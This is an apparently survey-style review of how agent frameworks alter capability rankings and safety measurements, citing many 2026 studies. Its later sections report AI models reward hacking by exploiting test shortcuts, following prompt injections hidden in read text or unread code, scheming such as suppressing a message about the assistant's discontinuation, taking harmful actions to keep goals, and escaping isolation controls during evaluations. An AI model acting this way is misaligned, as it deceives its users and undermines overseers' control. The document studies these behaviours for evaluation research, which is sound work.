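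| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They calculated the variance of each model's scores across the frameworks, which averages 18.5 squared percentage points, and the variance of each framework's scores across the models, which averages 2.4. The first average is 7.8 times the second. Splitting the variance in the same nine scores as above attributes 88% to the framework, 9% to the pairing of model and framework, and 3% to the model.

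The choice of models and frameworks made a high ratio likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked these models because they had nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they designed the frameworks to differ. They limit their thesis to comparable models and don't claim that 7.8 is universal. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every framework would have lowered the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.23.

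The differences between the models are also no larger than the noise. Within each framework, the best and worst models are 2.5 to 5 points apart. Two models in the same framework often disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, which gives the gap between them a standard error of about 4.5 points, so another sample of 100 tasks could easily reverse their order. The reruns used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the scores would change with different ones. The rerun scores are also surprisingly close, never differing by more than one point. If only five tasks changed outcome between two runs, a difference of about two points would be typical.

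Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that two models swapped order between two frameworks in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, because any two models must have the same order in at least two of the three frameworks. If the three models were equally good and their order in each framework were random, six reversals would still occur 47% of the time. These results are therefore good evidence that frameworks can change scores by 8.5 to 13 points, but weak evidence that one of these models suits a particular framework better than another does.

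### Unequal models on a leaderboard

Bulut's method treats the log-odds that an agent solves a task as the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and splits ability into contributions from the model, the framework and their pairing. On 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, it attributes 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the framework and 9% to the pairing. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one framework, so for most models the data can't separate the model's effect from the framework's.

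Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one framework or whose framework had only one model. This left 35 runs of ten models in ten frameworks. The shares became 81% for the model (95% interval 54% to 93%), 14% for the framework (2% to 39%) and 5% for the pairing (2% to 14%). These estimates are imprecise because so few models and frameworks remained. The Terminal-Bench estimate of the model's share is more precise, with an interval of 82% to 93%, because many more models in that data ran in several frameworks.

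Shares of variance make the smaller factor look less important than it is, because they come from squared differences. Even an 8% share can mean a difference that a developer would care about. On a Terminal-Bench task that an average agent solves half the time, switching to a framework that is one standard deviation better would raise the success rate to about 62%, while switching to a model that is one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%.

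The best evidence that rankings transfer comes from Terminus 2, the framework in which the Terminal-Bench team ran many models. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models using only their runs in other frameworks, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found 15 cases where the same two models had run in the same two frameworks. The models changed order between frameworks in two of these cases, both with small gaps between their scores.

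Leaderboards may make pairings look less important than they are, because teams rarely submit bad matches. But Bulut's pairing term also includes differences between framework versions and chance variation between runs, which could make pairings look more important. Just two runs with faulty result files made the pairing variance more than five times as large before Bulut removed them.

Running every model in every framework avoids the problem of selective submissions. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five frameworks, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and searching patient records. The framework and its pairing with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. For example, Gemma 4's success rate on questions about long patient histories was 49% in ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. No framework was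 best for every model and task. The frameworks usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in scores on the questions answered in every framework.

In other comparisons, the framework appears to matter about as much as the model. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), scores on the Claw-SWE-Bench benchmark shifted by 27.4 points with the choice of framework and by 29.4 with the choice of model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits the SWE-bench leaderboards and estimates effects that span 37.6 points for frameworks and 47.9 for models. A range depends only on the two extremes, so one very poor framework can make it large even if the others hardly differ.

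*How good is your harness?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that picking the best framework gains about as much as picking the best model. This result is harder to reconcile with Bulut because both papers use Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gain from the best choice also depends on extremes, which may explain part of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

### A ceiling that more tasks cannot raise

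Generalizability theory gives a more useful way to ask whether a ranking will survive. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s for tests and ratings of people, where a student's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the student. Its main idea is that a test's reliability depends on what we want to rank and which changes in conditions the ranking should survive, so we have to specify both first.

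Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agents. Suppose we want to rank models, and each model attempts t tasks in each of n frameworks. The reliability of the ranking is

R = σ²M / (σ²M + σ²MT/t + σ²MA/n + σ²E/(tn))

σ²M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and frameworks. The other terms can change the order of the models. σ²MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, σ²MA measures how much they differ in which frameworks suit them, and σ²E is the remaining variation. A framework that raises every model's score equally does not appear in the formula because it leaves the order unchanged. R is 1 if the ranking contains no error and 0 if it contains nothing else.

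Adding tasks shrinks the terms that are divided by t, but it does nothing to σ²MA/n. With unlimited tasks, the reliability therefore reaches a ceiling:

R(max) = σ²M / (σ²M + σ²MA/n)

If both variances equal 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 with one framework, 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67 with two and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.80 with four. Reaching 0.90 would take nine frameworks. Testing models on 10,000 tasks in one framework would give a very precise ranking for that framework, but that ranking could still poorly predict how the models rank in another.

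Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances for nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of about 30,000 agent runs. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 when they ranked fixed configurations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when they ranked the underlying models. The ranges differ because how well a model works with a framework is part of what we want to know when we choose a complete agent, but a source of error when we rank models alone.

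Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over several benchmarks helps more, because it averages out each model's advantage on a particular benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

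They also estimated how similarly two randomly chosen frameworks would rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.00 to 0.58) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). These intervals are wide, and each benchmark had runs from only two or three frameworks, which is very little evidence about how much frameworks in general change a ranking.

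A model and framework that work well together on one benchmark may work badly together on another, so developers can't assume that a pairing's advantage will carry over to different tasks. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran models in four frameworks on six benchmarks and measured how often runs ended normally with a gradable result. Some pairings did better on one benchmark than expected from the averages for their model and framework, but worse than expected on another.

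The ceiling formula helps to settle Bulut's dispute with Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Bulut's Terminal-Bench estimates are 2.40 for σ²M and 0.10 for σ²MA, so even one framework gives a ceiling of 2.40/2.50 = 0.96, and the leaderboard's ranking can survive a change of framework. In the grid of nine scores, the three models average 58.2%, 59.0% and 57.2% across the frameworks. The pairing effects alone could produce differences this small, so the grid has no clear ranking, and the usual estimate of σ²M and the ceiling are both zero.

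The larger the average gap between two models, the less likely a change of framework is to reverse their ranking. If we use Bulut's pairing variance for Terminal-Bench and assume a normal distribution, a model that is better by about two points on average would fall behind in roughly 40% of frameworks, while one that is better by 15 to 20 points would do so in only about 1%. The pairing variance includes some noise from reruns, so the true figures are probably a little lower.

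Many published score differences are closer to two points than to 20. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring submissions among the top 30 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The median gap was one task out of 500, although neighbours typically had different results on 61 tasks. None of the 29 gaps was statistically significant, so the order of neighbouring submissions isn't established even for the frameworks that produced the scores.

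### Do better models depend less on the framework?

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the framework matters less with each generation of models. On SWE-bench Verified, two frameworks' scores differed by 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 points with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Pairs of agents with the same model also had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, on more tasks with newer models. The share was 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% for Opus 4.5. For agents with different models in the same framework, it was 47% to 88%.

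The shrinking gap is less impressive than it looks because the figures don't all compare the same frameworks. The first two compare OpenHands with SWE-agent, and the third compares OpenHands with Sonar. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data also include Claude 4 Sonnet in a third framework, from the company EPAM, where it solved 76.8% of tasks. Including that result widens Claude 4 Sonnet's gap from 3.8 to 10.2 points.

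The evidence for growing agreement is stronger. Some of the increase comes from higher scores, because two agents that each solve almost 80% of tasks will agree by chance more often than two that solve 53% and 34%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, still rises from about 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.79 for Opus 4.5.

Liu and colleagues' audit includes more frameworks and shows a slower decline in the spread of scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores span 29.8 points across nine frameworks, while Claude 4 Sonnet's span 19.8 points across eight. Part of each range has causes other than the choice of framework, since scores differed by a median of 5.4 points when teams later resubmitted the same model and framework. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, presumably partly because the company kept changing its framework.

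The audit also shows that one framework's advantage over another depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's framework solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent, but with Claude 4 Sonnet the gap was 51. It beat another framework, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lost to it with GPT-4o. Six of nine such interactions between framework and model were statistically significant. This is consistent with Bulut's finding that model-framework pairings account for a small share of the variance, since a statistically significant effect can still be small.

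Some newer models still score very differently in different frameworks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, wrote in late 2025 that frameworks matter most for weaker models, but it reported differences on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose framework. A good model can evidently still do badly in a framework that doesn't suit the task.

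*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* directly tested whether more capable models show smaller gaps between frameworks. Its author, Jason Starace, predicted before collecting data that they would. Five models attempted each GAIA question three times in each of three frameworks: a simple loop, one with separate planner, worker and reviewer roles, and one that wrote a plan before carrying it out. The table shows the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst frameworks, in percentage points. A software fault broke some of the Claude runs, so the table gives two versions of the results for the harder level.

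| | Level 1, broken runs left out | Level 2, broken runs left out | Level 2, broken runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier level, the gap shrinks from Haiku, the smallest Claude model, to Opus, the largest, as predicted. On the harder level it doesn't shrink steadily in either version, and in one of them Opus has the largest gap. The 28-point figure is probably too high. The fault occurred when Claude fetched web pages and mostly affected the two structured frameworks. If questions that need web pages are harder than average, leaving out the broken runs makes those frameworks look better than they are. The simple loop also had different tools, with a full browser instead of web search and no text editor, so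 the gap doesn't come only from how the frameworks organise the work.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) adds little evidence because its test was small. It ran three models in the four frameworks that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Each model attempted only 15 tasks per framework, once each, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The same model's score changed by up to 27 points between frameworks, a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one framework and came last in another. The framework accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%, with nearly all the rest coming from other sources, such as the tasks.

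Another experiment in the same paper may explain why the effect fades on some tasks and not on others. The agent had to collect trade records page by page from an unreliable data service and remove the duplicates. In the original framework, the software did nearly all of this, and seven models submitted identical, fully correct results. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues left those steps to the model, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still got perfect scores, but GPT-4o fell to 0.40 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero.

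The framework made no difference to the four stronger models because they could already do the steps it took over. It made a large or total difference to the other three. By the same logic, a strong model would also benefit from a framework if the tasks were hard enough. That would fit the GAIA results, where Opus depended on the framework only on the harder questions.

Results with more recent models are mixed. Liu and Han found that changing the framework on hard SWE-bench tasks altered no more outcomes than a rerun did. Yet in *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7's scores on office tasks differed widely between frameworks. Perhaps coding frameworks have converged on designs that current models handle well, while frameworks for other work have not. None of these experiments includes the flagship models of autumn 2026. A useful test of those models would need tasks they still often fail, because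 a model that solves every task in every framework gets the same score in all of them.

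## Do safety findings survive a change of framework?

Developers mostly measure safety on a bare model, which gets one question and gives one answer. Anyone who uses that model in an agent assumes that the result still holds inside a framework. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this assumption with 60,112 scored responses. Two simple frameworks hardly changed the average safety score and another lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, but individual models' scores changed far more than these averages suggest.

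### Six models, four benchmarks

Gringras tested six models from February 2026 on the same questions in four setups. With direct prompting, the model answers in a single call. In ReAct, it can alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent framework, a second copy of the model acts as a critic and checks the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, after which the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls, known as workers, each answer one, and a final call combines their answers.

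The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people. Some passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The sycophancy benchmark asks for an opinion after the user has revealed their own. These three are multiple-choice. The fourth benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound harmful.

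Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, but later made some changes. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them and kept the old ones as a control. Gringras also added a sixth model and dropped 2,000 sycophancy responses that had come from the wrong version of Gemini.

The plan included an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is negligible rather than merely undetected. Gringras counted a framework as equivalent to direct prompting if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 percentage points of zero. On average, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct prompting, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent framework and 68.6% in map-reduce. ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3) and the multi-agent framework (−1.4 to −0.3) both passed, with intervals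 well within the margin. Those intervals also exclude zero, so both frameworks were very slightly worse than direct prompting.

The separate benchmarks look much less equivalent. The table shows the change from direct prompting in percentage points, for the same models and questions.

| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
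| Sycophancy resistance | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusing only harmful requests | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these 12 differences pass the equivalence test: ReAct's on the first three benchmarks and the multi-agent framework's on refusals. The multi-agent average is close to zero because a loss on bias questions cancels gains elsewhere, so it depends on which benchmarks are included.

A single benchmark score can combine opposite changes. In the multi-agent framework, accuracy on BBQ rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage left the answer open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage gave the answer. The critic probably made the models too cautious, which is not what people usually mean by "biased". Map-reduce's gain on refusals is also misleading, because three quarters of those requests are harmless and a model can raise its score by refusing less of everything. GPT-5.2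 refused fewer harmless requests in map-reduce (37.1% instead of 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2% instead of 94.4%).

### The missing answer options

Map-reduce did badly on BBQ and TruthfulQA at least partly because the model nearly always leaves out the answer options when it splits a multiple-choice question into new sub-questions. Gringras traced 150 runs and found options in 75 of the prompts going into this step, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts that came out of it. The workers therefore answer as if the question were open-ended. The final call sees the options, but has to choose one based on answers that the workers wrote without them.

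To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
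| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but the share ranged from 91% for Opus to 0% for Llama 4. Missing options therefore seem to be a major cause of the loss, though not the only one. The added instruction telling workers to consider the options may also have helped.

A small comparison of two versions of map-reduce supports the same conclusion. Unlike Gringras's version, LangChain's also shows the workers the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 4 points in LangChain's version and by 28 in Gringras's, so a safety finding about "map-reduce" would not transfer even between these two implementations.

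Longer reasoning doesn't explain why scores fell under map-reduce. When Gringras prompted five models to reason at length in a single call, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by between 5.5 and 30 points on the same questions.

The wording of a framework's internal prompts can matter more than the number of calls. Gringras built several four-call chains that differed only in how forcefully they told the model to check its answer. On BBQ, the mildest chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points for each of the six models. The most forceful chain, which told the model to look for bias, lowered accuracy for all of them, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. On TruthfulQA, a forceful instruction to look for misconceptions raised all six models' scores, by up to 18.7 points. A description such as "four calls with a review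 step" would not distinguish between these chains.

### Multiple choice or open-ended?

Because map-reduce changes the form in which workers see a question, Gringras also tested the effect of form alone. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each of these differences is larger than the change that ReAct or the multi-agent framework made to the overall average.

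The measured level of sycophancy depends on the test format, but the model's underlying disposition may not differ between formats. A program scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gap. The tasks also differ, since a model may choose a sycophantic option that it would not have written on its own. Neither score is the model's real level of sycophancy, though the open-ended test may be closer to what a deployed agent does when it writes free text.

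The format can also change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple choice (57.1% against 42.1%), but less often in open-ended answers (60.0% against 75.0%). But this comparison uses only 70 questions. On the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus did better than GPT-5.2 with direct prompting, so the reversal may partly reflect which questions were in the smaller sample.

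The format effect doesn't directly explain why map-reduce lowers scores, because open-ended answers scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks where map-reduce lowered scores most. The drop more likely occurs when the final call has to turn open-ended answers into one of the options, but Gringras did not test that step separately.

Scoring errors can also create differences between frameworks. In one test, CrewAI and another framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, appeared to differ by 48 points on factual questions about AI. The scoring program searched each response for a single capital letter as the answer, and in the Agents SDK's long responses it counted the pronoun "I" as one. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the responses, after statistical checks had missed it.

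### Opposite changes behind an average

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had almost no effect on average. The table shows the percentage of non-sycophantic answers for each model.

| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
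| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

In map-reduce, Opus became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 became 18.8 points less so. Neither the harm to Opus nor the benefit to Llama 4 is visible in the average.

The models rank in the same order under direct prompting, ReAct and the multi-agent framework, so testing with direct prompting would identify the least sycophantic model for all three. In map-reduce, Opus drops from first place to third, and the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 38 points to 16.

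The opposite changes may be due to how often the user's opinions got into the sub-questions. At least one sub-question mentioned the user's politics, values or stated views in 50.4% of Opus's runs and 25.8% of Llama 4's. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer in 18.7% of the runs with such a mention and 46.0% of those without. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions that led to a mention may have been more likely to draw sycophantic answers anyway.

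Gringras calculated that the choice of framework explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Even a 7-point drop in the safety rate in one of four conditions explains only about 0.5% of the variation. The variance of the four average safety rates is about 8.6 squared percentage points. Each response is either safe or unsafe, so with an average safety rate of about 74%, the variance between responses is 74 × 26, or roughly 1,900. Dividing 8.6 by 1,900 gives a little under 0.5%. Most of the remaining variation is between responses within the same condition, and no choice of framework could remove it.

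The 0.5% also leaves out interactions, such as the opposite changes in Opus and Llama 4. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four conditions were 47.5 points apart.

Gringras also used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably a single combined safety score would rank models if the benchmarks and frameworks changed. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Only five models had complete data, which is too few to tell whether such a ranking would be useless or very reliable. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks, so the low estimate is due more to combining four kinds of safety into one number than to differences between frameworks.

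### Simple frameworks and proxy benchmarks

The near-zero average for ReAct is weaker evidence about real agents than it seems. Gringras's version had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, but no access to the web or files. It called the model again only if the model used a tool. Only about a quarter of the runs with detailed records (3,517 of 14,441) include a tool call, so most of those runs amounted to a single call with a different prompt. A coding agent that reads files and runs commands for an hour differs much more from direct prompting.

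The benchmarks are also only proxies for the behaviour that worries people most. They use short questions to measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, and none of them tests whether an agent would deceive its users or help with an attack. A change of framework could affect those two behaviours more or less than it affects the benchmark scores.

Gringras built the software for the study mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it tested, so the software's prompts and parsing rules might suit Opus better than the other models. When Opus is excluded from the results, the loss in map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the tiny effects of the other two frameworks are no longer statistically significant. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Another team would need to repeat the study with independent software to rule out subtler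 advantages.

### Refusal of harmful requests

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested more realistic frameworks. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without five published frameworks for scientific work. Each model got three attempts at each request, and a request counted as a safety failure if at least one response gave real help. The table shows the change in failure rate from the bare model, in percentage points, for undisguised requests. A change of 2 points represents one request.

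| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests as a bare model and on 72% in DrugAgent, although the model itself was unchanged. The bare model's result transferred to STELLA but not to DrugAgent, and nobody could have predicted this from that result alone.

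The effect is smaller for the newer models in the table and disappears for GPT-6 Luna, but it returned when Lee and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which revises a request in response to the model's replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6 Luna without a framework and on 8% to 30% with one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. GPT-5.2 was already vulnerable without a framework, at 56%, and the frameworks changed its rate by −20 to +20 points. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once, so small differences between frameworks mean little.

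A framework with chemistry tools may increase harmful help by making the model more willing to give it, or by making the model more able to produce an answer that counts as real help. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, or show whether the instructions, the tools or the repeated calls cause the change. GPT-5.5 judged all the responses, including its own, but it did so both with and without the framework, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a 70-point difference.

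*AgentHarm* (2024), an older benchmark, found a similar gap between chatting and acting. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of harmful requests that needed only a written answer, but only 50.0% of the versions that required tools. The wording of the requests also changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the framework.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with a built-in shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. Seven models took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs overall, with rates from 20.8% to 76.1%.

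The models ran in different frameworks, which might explain some of this spread. To check, the team reran two models in OpenCode and matched each run to one in the model's usual framework with the same task, data and prompt. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% in Codex to 58.0% in OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% in Claude Code to 67.0%. With every type of task weighted equally, the changes were +4.7 points for GPT-5.4 (95% interval −3.8 to +13.2) and −4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−11.4 to +3.3).

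Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect of the framework, but this does not establish equivalence, because both intervals extend far beyond the 2-point margin Gringras used. The data do make an effect of more than 15 points very unlikely for either model. Sonnet took the shortcut more often than GPT-5.4 in both settings, so their ranking transferred, though the gap between them may have narrowed.

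Adding a rule against relying on shortcuts to the prompt cut GPT-5.4's reward-hacking rate by 24.4 points, a larger effect than the change of framework had. The same rule made no difference to Kimi K2.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points higher with it, though that increase could be due to chance. Frameworks come with their own instructions, so one that included such a rule might reduce reward hacking in one model and do nothing for another.

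### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's description, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) tested every pairing of its models and frameworks against four sets of 200 attacks. Whether an attack succeeded depended on both the model and the framework. The framework mattered especially when the malicious instruction was in text the model could read, because a stronger model or a more cautious framework sometimes resisted it. Attacks hidden in program code worked more consistently, since the agent often ran the code without reading it. A finding that a model notices malicious text is therefore of little use in a framework that lets the model run code it hasn't read.

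*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) tested 65 attacks, including prompt injections, in each of two frameworks. In the more secure one, Microsoft's AutoGen, agents rejected 52.3% of the attacks. But the study also counted an attack as rejected if the agent made no progress towards the attacker's goal. An agent that often breaks down would look secure by this measure, so a difference between frameworks could reflect how reliable the agents are as well as how cautious they are. Reporting how often the agent completes its legitimate task, as the larger study does, helps to separate the two.

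### Scheming

Scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve, has the least evidence. No published experiment appears to measure it with the same models in several complete frameworks. Two studies come close by varying some of the things a framework controls.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied 12 features of the situation across 23 models and 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, telling it to act independently, and telling it not to do things that people would disapprove of. Frameworks often supply such instructions, so frameworks with different default prompts could plausibly produce different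 rates of this behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend studying how the rate of misbehaviour changes when one feature changes, rather than the rate itself. In the first versions of their scenarios, the models typically did nothing wrong, and the team had to make adjustments to get any cases to study. The absolute rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers construct the test. An effect such as "a conflict of goals doubles the odds" might transfer better, but nobody has checked this across frameworks.

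Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on dilemmas where it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They presented the same dilemmas in several forms. In the simplest, the model chose between two labelled answers, and in the most complex, it had to discover the dilemma by reading a simulated mailbox with tools. Adding a fictional story made the model refuse more often, but largely preserved the ranking of the dilemmas by how likely they were to lead to harm. Harmful actions became more common when the model had to respond with a tool call instead of free text, and less common when it had to find the relevant facts itself.

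They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

P(harmful action) = P(decision) × P(harmful | decision)

Suppose a model reaches a decision, meaning it either takes the harmful action or refuses it, in 80% of runs in framework A and 20% of runs in framework B. If 25% of its decisions are harmful in A and 50% in B, the overall rates of harmful action are 20% and 10%. Framework B looks twice as safe, although the model's decisions there are twice as likely to be harmful. In Jaipersaud and Creager's agentic tests, the low rate of harmful actions came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. A framework that helped the same model find the relevant messages more often could therefore produce more harmful actions without making the model more willing to cause harm.

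## What should a report say about the framework?

Ma and colleagues advise researchers to report the framework "as context rather than caveat". This means describing it as one of the conditions under which they found a result, so that others can compare those conditions with their own, rather than as a warning that the result may not generalise.

A paper might find that agents do better when they test their edits, and warn that this may not hold in other frameworks. That warning applies to nearly every study of agents, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to have an agent test its edits. More useful context would include the framework's name and version, its limit of 100 turns, and the fact that its instructions tell the agent to run tests. A developer whose framework has no such instruction would then have a specific reason to doubt that the finding applies. With these details,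 other researchers could also add the result to a meta-analysis like Ma and colleagues'.

Leaving out the framework can be especially misleading in safety research. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and compromised some of its own and other organisations' systems. OpenAI then developed an evaluation to measure this tendency. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could be more than 100 times lower in a production framework, with its system prompt, than in the research set-up. The figure comes from OpenAI and applies to one evaluation. Even so, if a report gave either rate without naming the framework, a reader who applied it to the other set-up could be wrong by a factor of 100.

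### Two lists of what to record

A report should give more than the framework's name, because people run the same framework with different instructions, tools and limits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found larger differences between their frameworks than between similar models, and they propose a "Harness Card" with seven layers. Gertler and colleagues propose a "portable specification" with eight components, plus the model and a record of changes. The table shows where each proposal puts the same information.

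| | Harness Card | Portable specification |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Not a layer | Required for each role |
| Standing instructions | No separate field | Operational knowledge |
| Tools | Tool | Tool and action interfaces |
| History and memory | Context | Context and memory |
| Planning and stopping | Scheduling | Orchestration and planning |
| Time limits | Execution | Execution runtime and lifecycle management |
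| Isolation from other systems | Execution | Sandboxing |
| Actions that need approval | Governance | Permission model |
| Checks and logs | Verification; Observability | Verification, evaluation and observability |
| Changes during a run | No field | Records at the start, at each change and at the end |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues fill in a card for the most elaborate of their three frameworks. This framework allows 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each and 32,000 tokens of context. It summarises old steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones, and retries a failed tool call up to three times. In their full specification, the minimal framework has a limit of 200,000 tokens and no check for repeated actions. A study of how often agents repeat themselves could therefore get different results from the two frameworks.

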